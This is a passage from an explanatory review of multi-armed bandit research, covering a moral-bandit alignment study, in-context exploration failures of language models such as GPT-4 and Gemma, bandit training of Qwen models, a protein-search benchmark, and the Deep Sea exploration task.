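On the main measure of alignment, which uses all pairs, agents with more human-like similarity judgements made more bad choices during learning for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents chose more actions just below the cutoff of 50 but far fewer with scores near 0, and their mean rewards were higher. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Adding up how far each bad choice fell below 50 would test it directly.

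The correlation also depends on which pairs are used to measure alignment. During learning, the agent uses only the 300 similarities among its 25 actions. If alignment is measured on those pairs alone, the correlation is negative for nine of the ten qualities and practically zero for integrity. The effect is still much weaker than in the simulations.

The correlations are far stronger for the new actions, and strongest when alignment covers the pairs that link learned and new actions, as the theory predicted. Difficulty is the exception, and Wynn and colleagues suspect that one shared set of similarities doesn't help there because people disagree too much about which actions are difficult. A "bad" choice in this case is also only an easy action, so it has little to do with harm.

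The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. A correlation of 0.139 needs nearly 800 data points to reach p < 0.0001, so the analysis must have treated each model's 100 runs as separate data points. But alignment varies only between the 20 models, and with 20 independent points a correlation has to be about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level. The models also differ in other ways, such as capability, which may make their similarity judgements both more human-like and more useful without one causing the other.

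A further experiment partly answers this by gradually blending each model's matrix with the human one. Performance improved for every model, which suggests the human ratings contain useful information the models' similarities lack.

But a high Spearman correlation doesn't guarantee a good kernel. Squaring similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 keeps their order but changes them to 0.64 and 0.01, so rewards spread very differently. This may be why GPT-3.5's similarities worked well in an earlier version of the study despite an alignment of only 0.147.

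Human similarity ratings are also harder to reduce to one matrix than Wynn and colleagues assumed. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites evidence from the psychologist Amos Tversky that people's similarity judgments depend on context and on the order of comparison. Wynn and colleagues assumed that order makes no difference and used the same ratings for all ten qualities, although two actions may be alike in fairness and quite different in compassion.

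### The test with text length

A control experiment replaced human values with a trivial quantity, the number of characters in each description, and used a matrix in which two descriptions are similar if they have nearly the same length. The table shows mean reward out of 100 and the number of bad choices in 1,000 rounds.

| Similarities | Reward | Learning: mean reward | Learning: bad choices | New actions: mean reward | New actions: bad choices |
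|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Text length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Human | Text length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

The results for new actions provide the best evidence that human similarity judgements can reduce harm. With the human ratings, the agent made 18 bad choices in 1,000 rounds on morality, although it had never received feedback on any of those actions. The same ratings helped little with text length, so the benefit came from the information they contain about morality. The benefit was much smaller for some other qualities, such as compassion, where the agent made 410 bad choices with the human ratings and 562 with the length-based ones.

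The learning results are harder to interpret. People's ratings should have little to do with text length, yet the agent that used them made only 72 bad choices while learning about length. The agent that used length-based similarities made 594 while learning about morality, even though those similarities were just as irrelevant to its task. One likely reason is that the length-based matrix treats two descriptions of nearly equal length as almost the same action, so the agent struggles to learn that one is good and the other bad. If human ratings separate the actions more clearly, the agent can learn about each one individually even when the similarities are irrelevant. The control therefore changes both the meaning of the similarities and the structure of the matrix, whereas shuffling the human ratings among the actions would change only the meaning.

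A similarity matrix also adds little during learning, because the human scores run from 0 to 100 while the noise still has a standard deviation of 1. One pull reveals an action's score almost exactly. An agent without the matrix could try each of the 25 actions once and then choose the best one on offer. It would make at most about 25 bad choices, plus those in rounds where all ten actions on offer were bad.

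The agent with human ratings made 38 bad choices on morality, a count that also includes rounds where a bad choice was unavoidable. Such rounds come up about once in 1,000 if 15 of the 25 actions are bad, but about 57 times in 1,000 if 20 are bad. The figures therefore don't show whether the human ratings helped or hurt compared with using no similarities. The researchers could have tested this by running an agent without similarities on the same actions. Their Thompson sampling baseline can't provide that comparison if it used the same success formula on unscaled scores, because even an action rated 10 out of 100 would then succeed 99.995% of the time.

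The length-based matrix did poorly on new actions even when the reward was text length itself, though it used the same form of formula as perfect similarity in the simulations. Wynn and colleagues found that a few runs with unlucky divisions of the actions had lowered its average, and that it usually matched or beat the human ratings. A similarity matrix derived from the right scores can therefore fail badly if the agent learns from the wrong examples.

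These scores are averages over small groups of English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the actions all come from one category of moral scenario. An average of 50 can mean that everyone finds an action neutral or that half find it wrong. Wynn and colleagues warn against using their dataset to judge whether a model is safe or moral.

### Language models that choose directly

In another version of the task, nine language models read descriptions of the ten actions and the rewards for earlier choices, then named the action to take. They made almost no immoral choices. The highest average for any model was 2.9, and most were below 1. More human-like similarity judgements were still associated with fewer immoral choices, but the correlation was only −0.16.

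Wynn and colleagues call this a ceiling effect and attribute it to the models' training on human preferences. A model that already knows stealing is wrong can avoid it without feedback, so the task tests what the model knew beforehand more than how safely it learns. The researchers suggest a harder task, perhaps one that rewards an unusual user's preferences, which the model can't guess from the descriptions. Another 28 models, which had no chatbot training, gave no usable answers, so the results describe only models that had already learned to respond to such questions.

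### Related tests in 2026

Agreement with people also helps learning in some other settings. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), "alignment" has a different meaning and refers to how an AI's confidence relates to a person's own. Learning methods that relied on this relationship had lower regret than a standard baseline on three of four tasks, even though the alignment was imperfect. The exception was the task where the relationship held least well.

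*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) compared human similarity judgments with those of image encoders, which are programs that turn pictures into lists of numbers. The trained encoders' judgments had correlations with the human ones ranging from 0.23 to 0.91. But the human judgments did not reliably predict which pairs of categories were hard for a learning program to tell apart. The samples were small, so the result is inconclusive.

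In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) look more directly at how feedback on one kind of behaviour spreads to others. They trained four open language models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' behaviour on 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. If a model acted against some other value in 40% of test scenarios before training and 20% after, the effect on that value was 0.5, because training had closed half of the gap to zero.

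They then checked whether similar values affected each other more. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. They measured it with an embedding model that Wynn and colleagues had also used, and whose agreement with human ratings in that earlier work was 0.203. The best methods compared the language model's internal activity when it followed or violated each value, and reached a correlation of 0.45. No symmetric similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89.

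In the bandit experiment, the researchers supply the similarity matrix, so they control how rewards spread. A language model forms its own representations in training, and Liu and colleagues' result suggests that these representations can't be inferred from the wording of the values. They cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Liu and colleagues didn't test human similarity ratings, so it remains open whether a model with more human-like representations would have fewer such side effects.

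## What have bandit tests shown about language-model agents?

The language models in the moral bandit could rely on prior knowledge. To test whether a model can learn by exploring, researchers give it arms it starts with no information about. In each round, a program sends the model a prompt that describes the task and lists the results so far, and the model replies with its choice of arm. The model's weights stay fixed during the run, so it can learn only from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

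### GPT-4 on the hard bandit

*Can large language models explore in-context?* set the pattern for later tests. It used three models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The main test was the hard bandit from earlier sections, with five arms and a gap of 0.2. The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, with two options each, which gives 32 designs:

- The model either presses buttons or chooses advertisements for visitors to a website.
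- The wording is neutral or hints that the model should balance exploration and exploitation.
- The history is a list of every round or a summary with each arm's number of pulls and average reward.
- The model names one arm or gives a probability for each arm, from which the program then draws.
- The model answers at once or reasons step by step first, which is known as chain-of-thought.

The most basic prompt used buttons, neutral wording, a full list and a single answer without reasoning. In more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds, GPT-4 with this prompt had a suffix failure, meaning that from some point on it never pulled the best arm again. In the other runs, it pulled the best arm nearly all the time. The table shows results for other prompts in ten runs of 100 rounds each. $K\cdot$MinFrac is high if the agent keeps pulling all the arms about equally often, and the last column shows how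 often the agent made the same choice as a greedy agent.

| Agent | Suffix failures | $K\cdot$MinFrac | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Basic prompt + hint to explore | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| Basic prompt + summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| Basic prompt + reasoning | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Basic prompt + probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
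| Hint, summary, reasoning and a reminder to reason | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |

None of these single changes fixed the basic prompt. The summary alone made GPT-4 almost purely greedy. Asking for probabilities replaced the suffix failures with uniform-like failures, in which the model never narrowed down its choices. The researchers judged only one combination of model and prompt a success: GPT-4 with the hint, the summary and a reminder to reason at the end of every prompt.

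With the basic prompt, GPT-4 made the greedy choice in only about half of the rounds, but it tended to stay with one arm for several rounds at a time, whether or not that arm had the best record. On the easy bandit, most GPT-4 prompts produced greedy behaviour but few suffix failures, because a greedy agent often avoids them when the gap is large.

The evidence for the one success is thin. Ten runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers therefore ran the successful prompt 40 more times, for 200 rounds each, and compared it with a version that replaced the summary with a full list. Suffix failures occurred in one run with the summary (3%) and five with the list (12%). A difference this large would arise by chance in about one comparison in five. The list version also had the higher median reward, although the median doesn't reveal a minority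 of bad runs, as with classical agents. The summary probably helped, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that GPT-4 needed it.

The researchers also tried a shorter test, in which they gave GPT-3.5 the first 30 rounds of a run played by another agent and asked only for its next choice. The results depended too much on which agent had played those rounds. Even UCB chose the least-tried arm 46% of the time after 30 random pulls, but 9% of the time after 30 pulls of its own. An agent's exploration is therefore hard to judge from isolated decisions, so researchers need complete runs.

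### Greed, repetition and the rule the model didn't follow

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such failures in Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models played 64 ten-armed bandits for 50 rounds each. When they reasoned step by step, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models stopped trying new arms after about ten rounds. An agent choosing at random would have tried 99.5% of the arms over the 50 rounds.

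Some of that coverage may be accidental, because the program pulled a random arm whenever a reply contained no valid choice. But low coverage isn't always a mistake. By the rule of thumb from the section on coverage, an agent with 50 rounds should ignore some arms if there are more than about seven. With 20 arms, the larger models tried at most 45% of them and still had lower regret than UCB, which had to use 20 of its 50 rounds to try every arm once. Schmied and colleagues call this result an artefact of the short run.

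Schmied and colleagues wrote histories in which one arm appeared up to 100 times in a row and asked each model for its next choice. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards. The researchers call this frequency bias and suspect that it comes from training on text, where continuing a pattern is usually right. The largest model chose the most frequent arm only 14% of the time, though it remained greedy.

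Schmied and colleagues then tested whether the largest model fails because it doesn't know how to explore. The prompt told it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. The model identified the arm with the highest score in 87% of cases. Even when its calculation was right, it pulled that arm only 21% of the time and made a greedy choice 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). They call this a knowing-doing gap.

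They counted a choice as "greedy" if it had the highest UCB score among the arms the model had already tried. Such a choice can differ from the correct one only while at least one arm is still untried. So the model had correctly calculated that it should try a new arm, but then chose one it had already tried. Another result supports this reading: when the program made the agent try every arm once at the start, the largest model came close to UCB's performance. It could choose sensibly among arms it had tried, but didn't explore the others on its own.

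### Training a model on bandits

A model that doesn't explore when asked might learn to through one of two common kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights so that it imitates a good algorithm's choices. In reinforcement learning, the model plays many bandits itself, and training makes the answers that earned more reward more likely.

Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to lower regret in their two smaller models. The smallest model's coverage on ten arms first dropped, then ended 12 percentage points higher after 30,000 updates. An extra reward of 1 for each new arm tried during training raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%. Training also cut the frequency bias from 70% to 35% after short repetitions, but much of it remained after long ones. Supervised training on 1.6 million of UCB's choices brought the model's regret to about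 UCB's level.

Lower average regret does not show what the model has learned. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined what Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models learned, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. In their main setting, five arms had mean rewards drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and each reward had noise with variance 1. The prompt summarized each arm's pulls and average reward. Training runs lasted 50 rounds, and the test used 64 runs of 300 rounds.

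The study compared supervised fine-tuning with three kinds of reinforcement learning, each with a different training reward. The first used the bandit's own noisy rewards. The second removed the noise by scoring each pull from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best. The third gave 1 when the model's choice matched UCB's and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for the larger model. The last column counts runs in which the agent never pulled the best arm from round 150 on.

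| Agent | Mean reward, first 50 rounds | Mean reward, 300 rounds | Suffix failures in 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Supervised on UCB's choices | 0.92 | 1.05 | 4 |
| Rewarded with the bandit's rewards | 0.81 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Rewarded by each arm's true mean | 0.84 | 1.01 | 4 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 6 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 3 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0 |
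| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 16 |

All four kinds of training raised the model's average reward to about the level of the classical algorithms, even in runs six times as long as those in training. But the trained models abandoned the best arm in 17 of 256 runs, while the untrained model never did. Chen and colleagues also found that in each run the trained models pulled the best arm either nearly always or very rarely, as GPT-4 had.

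Chen and colleagues conclude that the trained models have more suffix failures than both the untrained model and the best algorithms. The comparison with the untrained model is convincing for the model that learned to match UCB, which had six failures to the untrained model's zero. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The evidence that the trained models fail more often than the best algorithms is weaker. Chance would produce a difference of six failures to UCB's three about half the time, and the model trained on the bandit's own rewards failed exactly as often as UCB.

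The UCB in this table also explores riskily little. Its bonus is $0.5\sqrt{\ln t/n(a)}$, which Chen and colleagues chose because it did well on their training bandits. With normally distributed rewards, it explores as if the noise had a variance of 1/8, when the true variance is 1. Fan and Glynn's result on misjudged noise implies that its expected regret grows at least roughly like $T^{7/8}$. A model that performs as well as this UCB over 300 rounds has therefore matched an agent that would do badly in very long runs.

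### Why 50 rounds of average reward favour giving up early

The results in the table are part of the explanation. Over 50 rounds, the greedy agent averaged a reward of 0.91 per round, the same as UCB and far more than Thompson sampling, although it abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its runs. Training based only on average reward over 50 rounds would therefore not favor UCB over the greedy agent, and would favor either one over an agent that explores as much as Thompson sampling.

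Exploration is also worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to benefit from what the agent learns. Suppose an arm has a 95% chance of being 0.5 worse than the current favourite and a 5% chance of being 0.5 better, and five more pulls would show which. Those pulls reduce the agent's reward by 2.25 on average. If the arm is better, the agent gains 0.5 in each later round, so the expected gain is 0.025 per round. The pulls are therefore worth making only if at least 90 rounds remain afterwards. In a run of 50 rounds, the agent should give up on the arm, and in a run of 300 it should usually keep testing it. The prompt that Chen and colleagues print doesn't include the number of rounds left, so a model that learned how much to explore in 50-round runs has no way to tell when a run calls for a different amount.

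The model that learned to match UCB shows how such a habit can look like good exploration. In 98% of its written explanations, it used a formula close to UCB's:

$$\bar\mu(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n(a)+1)}{n(a)}}.$$

UCB uses $\ln t$ where the model's version uses $\ln(n(a)+1)$, which is why UCB always returns to a neglected arm. In the model's version, the bonus depends only on the arm's own pulls, so an arm's score never changes once the agent stops pulling it.

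Suppose two arms have means of 1 and 0.5, and the first pull of the better arm gives −0.5. A result that low or lower happens about 7% of the time. The agent switches to the other arm, which averages 0.5. With $C = 0.5$, UCB returns to the better arm around round 125. Under the model's formula, the better arm's score stays at about −0.08, so the agent never returns unless the other arm's average falls sharply. The two formulas lead to the same choices during the first 50 rounds, so a training run of that length can't reveal the model's error.

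Chen and colleagues give a further reason. UCB itself becomes greedy as its bonuses shrink, and it made the greedy choice in 83% of the first 50 rounds. A model rewarded for matching UCB can therefore collect most of the reward by choosing greedily, without learning when UCB explores. In training, the many rounds of exploitation outweigh the few where exploration matters. When the model departed from its own formula, it made the greedy choice more than 86% of the time.

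Supervised training taught the model to calculate UCB scores in writing, but this carried over to new bandits only when its arithmetic was correct. After training only on rewards of 0 and 1, the model made systematic errors with negative rewards and then often did not use the scores it had calculated to choose an arm. Reinforcement learning gave more reliable results on unfamiliar bandits but was harder to get started. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve when its training signal came from each arm's true mean, although it did when the signal came from UCB's choices.

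These results show what one can expect from short runs and an average score, not that training makes models explore badly in general. Longer training runs, or an extra reward for exploring like the one Schmied and colleagues used, would change what the model has to learn, but neither group tested whether this removes suffix failures.

### When arms have names

UCB treats arms as interchangeable. If the experimenter swaps two arms' names, the algorithm makes the same choices under the new names. A language model reads the names, and Austin and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. The section on coverage described two of their conditions, in which OLMo did perfectly with correct names and as badly as possible with swapped ones. The full experiment had four kinds of name:

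- ranks, such as "Highest" and "Lowest"
- descriptions that call for general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer choosing a field
- adjectives with a positive or negative tone, such as "Phenomenal" and "Repulsive"
- random strings, such as "f4tjo5"

The table shows regret in the clothing recommendation task, with the same three arms (75, 50 and 25 points) and the same 0-to-1 scale as before. The first number in each pair is for helpful names and the second is for misleading ones, where the best and worst arms have swapped names.

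| Agent | Ranks | General knowledge | Tone | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 / 0.22 | 0.07 / 0.56 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random strings, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB, whose regret of 0.15 comes from trying each arm once. OLMo's regret was 0.47, close to the 0.50 of random choice, although pulling each arm once would have revealed every arm's reward. Its regret fell to 0.29 when the prompt described the task as a multi-armed bandit.

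Some models beat UCB, which doesn't use names, when the names were helpful, but the same models did far worse than random choice when the names were misleading. The effect also depended on the task. When general knowledge was misleading, Qwen's regret was 0.86 with clothes but only 0.28 with fields, and Gemini's was 0.56 and 0.15. The clothing task also described the user's tastes and the climate, and Austin and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on its prior knowledge as a task becomes more complex.

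Trusting an arm's name is often sensible. Suppose the arm called "Highest" is the best one with probability $q$, and otherwise the worst. An agent that always pulls it has an expected regret of $1-q$, which is lower than UCB's 0.15 if the name is right more than 85% of the time. OLMo's behaviour is a failure because its choice never changed in response to the rewards. But it received 25 points in every round and tried no other arm, so the rewards gave it no evidence that 25 was poor.

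Whether rewards were positive or negative affected how much the language models explored. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 points from every reward, so the arms returned −25, −50 and −75. This leaves the gaps between arms unchanged, so UCB makes exactly the same choices. The language models explored much more, except where they were already trying every arm, and names had less influence on them. In a separate test, the program chose the model's first arm, returned a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model switched. Qwen and OLMo were far more likely to switch when the reward was negative, but its size had no clear effect.

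The language models behave as though they expect a reward of about zero or more. The greedy agent in the ten-armed testbed explored for a similar reason, because its starting estimates were high. Austin and colleagues attribute the models' behavior to how people write about rewards in their training text.

For an agent that reads, a bandit problem includes the names, the story and the sign of the rewards, as well as the reward distributions and horizon that formally define it. So two bandits with the same numbers can give different results, and a single regret figure mixes what the agent believed beforehand with what it learned. Random names remove much of the influence of prior beliefs, but they also remove knowledge that a model would have in real use. A good test therefore uses helpful, misleading and random names for the same arms and reports the results separately. Telling the model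 that names may mislead is not a substitute, because warnings and instructions to explore usually helped with misleading names and hurt with helpful ones, as with OLMo in the section on coverage. The size of these effects varied widely between models and tasks.

The experiment used only ten runs per condition, but the largest differences are far too big to be due to chance. It is less clear how these differences carry over to the strongest models, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is a small, fast model and the other two have 32 billion parameters.

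### Explore or measure again?

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested five language models on a task modelled on a protein laboratory. The task differs from a plain bandit but poses the same central choice. An agent has 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, to find a good candidate among 160,000. Each candidate is a string of four letters, and strings that differ by one letter tend to have related values. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value. At the end, the agent names one candidate and is scored only on that candidate's true value, as in simple regret.

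About 93% of candidates don't work. The program rejects an order for one of these and the agent has to submit another, so finding new ones that work takes some skill. The agent may also measure an old candidate again, and Karim and Keon call the fraction of measurements that are repeats the re-testing share. They compared the models with simple programs. One, the guessing rule, tries small changes to its best candidate so far and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. Another, the model-guided rule, also uses its readings to estimate which letters raise the value.

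The table shows averages for an artificial set of values, called the grid, and for real data on a protein called GB1. The researchers disguised the protein data so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The best candidate in each is worth 8.762. On the grid, the agent starts from a candidate worth 6.87.

| Agent | Grid: re-testing | Grid: final value | GB1: re-testing | GB1: final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
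| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |
| Model-guided rule | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 |

On the grid, all five models finished slightly below both programs, achieving 40% to 47% of the possible improvement, compared with 53% for the guessing rule. The differences on GB1 were much larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried an average of only 3.9 different candidates in 60 measurements, and DeepSeek V3.1 only 2.4. GPT-6.1 Sol finished ahead of the guessing rule on GB1, although Karim and Keon consider that lead uncertain.

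The right amount of re-testing depends on how close the best candidates are in value. On the grid, the ten best span no more than a third of the noise's standard deviation, so a single reading of each often ranks them in the wrong order. On GB1, they span about three standard deviations, and the guessing rule does best when it hardly re-tests.

Karim and Keon then looked for the cause of the re-testing. When they removed the noise, so that a second reading could add nothing, the three models that re-tested most still spent half to nearly all of their measurements on old candidates. Uncertainty about the readings therefore can't be the main cause. Giving the models a summary of each candidate's readings, similar to the one that seemed to help GPT-4 in 2024, changed the re-testing share by at most five percentage points, but giving them a list of ten promising new candidates reduced it sharply.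 On GB1, the list raised the final values of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. These models apparently re-tested because they couldn't come up with promising new candidates.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It explored about as well as the guessing rule on the grid, but in 78% of runs it had measured its final choice only once, so it often picked a candidate with a lucky reading. It made this mistake even though it sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning before a single round. When the researchers replayed its runs and used the last round to re-test the leading candidates, they recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

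These results call for caution because the study is a preprint from a company that offers the test as a benchmark, and the researchers chose the guessing rule's re-testing rate after seeing which one worked best. The models also had no tools and no notes of their own, though a working laboratory agent would probably have both. A stronger comparison is a small neural network that the researchers trained from scratch on other artificial grids. On the main study's grid, with the same budget and noise, it chose better final candidates than all five language models.

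### Which early failures persist

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the choice of what to sample from the use of the results. An agent samples from four buttons over 2 to 15 rounds, and up to three buttons may be unavailable in each round. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and at the end the agent must say which is the 90% button. Samples earn nothing, so pursuing reward can't be the cause of a poor result. The best strategy is always to sample the available button most likely to be the 90% button, and it succeeds in 67.8% of games.

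The 46 people who completed the task succeeded about 61% of the time, as did the best language model, GPT-5 mini. Across eight models, raising the reasoning setting from low to high reduced the loss from poor final judgements by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models judged the evidence at least as well as people did, but every model sampled less well, and the difference in sampling was statistically significant for 35 of the 36 combinations of model and setting.

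With little reasoning, GPT-5 sampled almost without regard to the evidence. Even late in a 15-round game, the button it sampled had about a 25% probability of being the red one, no better than chance. With extended reasoning, this rose to 61%, and the probability that its final answer was right, given what it had seen, rose from 52% to 80%. Guiomar and colleagues found that one open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more reasoning when it chose samples than when it gave its final answer, so a lack of reasoning about sampling doesn't seem to explain the poor sampling.

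Some early failures seem to come from using small or old models. Frequency bias dominated a model with 2 billion parameters but had mostly disappeared at 27 billion. Models gave invalid answers less often with extended reasoning. In Austin and colleagues' test, two of three models matched UCB without help when the arms had random names. However, the main version of that test had no noise, and noise usually gets a greedy agent stuck on a worse arm.

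Models are still sensitive to prompts, but in different ways. In 2024, a single reminder to reason made the difference between GPT-4's failures and its one success. In Karim and Keon's study, telling the model that it worked in a laboratory lowered re-testing by at most ten percentage points, and the one change of wording that seemed to work had almost no effect when they repeated it with new random seeds. But changing the names of the arms could still move a model from almost no regret to almost the maximum. Summaries no longer made much difference, but the tasks are not comparable here, because GPT-4 had to keep track of five given arms, while the later models ran out of ideas for new candidates and could not get them from a summary of old ones.

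Language models still choose poorly what to try next, and bandit tests show this most clearly. GPT-4 abandoned arms, Gemma left some untried, and Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 endlessly re-tested them. "Too greedy" describes only some of these failures. Even two models from the same developer, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, err in opposite directions. In most cases, though, the models were better at using the evidence they had than at deciding what evidence to get.

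One response is to leave that decision to an algorithm. According to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) had language models carry out the steps of an algorithm related to Thompson sampling, which worked much better than relying on prompting alone to produce exploration. Schmied and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea, forcing a first pull of every arm. This can't work where nobody can list the arms, as with 160,000 candidates and 60 measurements, but Karim and Keon's list of ten suggestions shows that a simple program can help there too.

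None of these three 2026 studies reran the hard bandit on the strongest current models, so it is still unknown whether those models have the suffix failures found in 2024. Showing that a model's failure rate is no higher than UCB's 2% would take about 150 runs without a failure, or 15,000 queries for each prompt.

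## What does a one-state test leave out?

In the bandit tests described so far, every pull yields an immediate reward from a fixed distribution. Apart from noise, that reward accurately measures what the experimenter wants. Many tasks lack at least one of these features, and an agent that does well in bandits can do very badly on them.

### Rewards that arrive late

Osband and colleagues designed Deep Sea, a task in the bsuite collection, so that random exploration fails. The agent starts each episode in the top left corner of a square grid with N rows. Each move takes it down one row and to the left or right, and the episode ends after N moves. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves to the left carry none. If the agent moves right every time, it also receives a reward of 1 at the end, for a total of 0.99. The agent has two actions, and which one moves it right differs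 from square to square, so always choosing the same action won't work.

With 20 rows, an agent that presses buttons at random collects the reward with probability $2^{-20}$, or about once in a million episodes. The test lasts 10,000 episodes, so more than 99% of such agents never collect the reward. An epsilon-greedy agent does even worse once it has learned that moving right brings a penalty. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it goes right only 5% of the time, and the chance of going right 20 times in a row is about $10^{-26}$.

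Replacing random choice with a good bandit algorithm doesn't help. Suppose the agent runs UCB separately in every square. The penalty for moving right is only 0.0005, far smaller than UCB's bonus, so the agent chooses both moves about equally often. It reaches the first square on the diagonal in half of its episodes, the next in a quarter, and so on. It therefore needs about a million episodes to find the reward, just like the random agent.

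In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call exploration myopic if the agent considers only what an action will reveal immediately. In deep exploration, the agent also considers what the action will allow it to learn later, so it may accept several losses in a row to reach a state where it can learn something.

Their method extends Thompson sampling. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a plausible value function, which is a set of estimates of how much reward will follow each move in each square. It then takes the move with the highest estimate in every square it reaches until the episode ends. If the draw overrates the unexplored corner, the agent uses all 20 moves to head there. An earlier algorithm made a new draw before every move, so the agent could change direction halfway and didn't explore deeply. In a bandit, an episode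 is a single pull, so the two versions behave identically in any bandit test.

When Osband and colleagues compared three neural-network agents on Deep Sea, only Bootstrapped DQN, which uses a similar idea, performed well on large grids, up to the test's limit of 50 rows. Researchers still use the task to test exploration, for example in *EUBRL* (2025).

### A bandit with a million arms

Deep Sea is formally a bandit too, with each possible sequence of 20 moves as an arm and each episode as a pull. It has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 arms. One gives a reward of 0.99, and the others give rewards between −0.0095 and 0. There is no noise, so one pull of the right arm identifies it.

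But an agent that treats these arms as unrelated has to try an average of about 524,000 of them before it finds the good one. Restricting the agent to a random subset of arms, which works well when good arms are common, would almost certainly exclude the only good arm here.

The conversion discards the fact that different sequences pass through the same squares. In a grid with 20 rows, the agent can reach only 210 squares and has two moves in each, so it has 420 moves to learn about instead of about a million sequences. The agent makes one move in the bottom row per episode, and that row has 40 possible moves, so trying every move takes at least 40 episodes. *ISL* (2019) likewise puts the best possible learning time for N rows on the order of N episodes, compared with $2^N$ without deep exploration.

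The conversion becomes even less useful if moves sometimes take the agent to an unintended square, as they can in a random version of Deep Sea. A fixed sequence of moves is then not enough, so each arm has to be a rule that assigns a move to every square. There are $2^{210}$ such rules, or about $10^{63}$.

### Do problems with many steps need more data?

Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) prove in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* that long episodes and unknown transitions between states add little to the amount of data an agent needs. This result seems to contradict the points above.

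Their agent plays $E$ episodes of $H$ moves each, in a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions. It always knows which state it is in, and the rewards and transitions follow the same rules at every move. Rewards are never negative, and the total for an episode is at most 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent's regret is then at most about

$$\sqrt{SAE} + S^2A.$$

In a contextual bandit with $S$ contexts, $A$ arms and $E$ rounds, every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least a constant times $\sqrt{SAE}$. Episodic reinforcement learning with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $E$ episodes needs about the same amount of data once $E$ exceeds roughly $S^3A$, because $\sqrt{SAE}$ is then the larger of the two terms in its regret bound. Episode length affects that bound only logarithmically.

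The algorithm behind this result adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does, but calculates values backwards from the end of the episode. The value of a move that leads to a little-known state therefore includes some of that state's bonus, which would encourage an agent to cross Deep Sea's grid.

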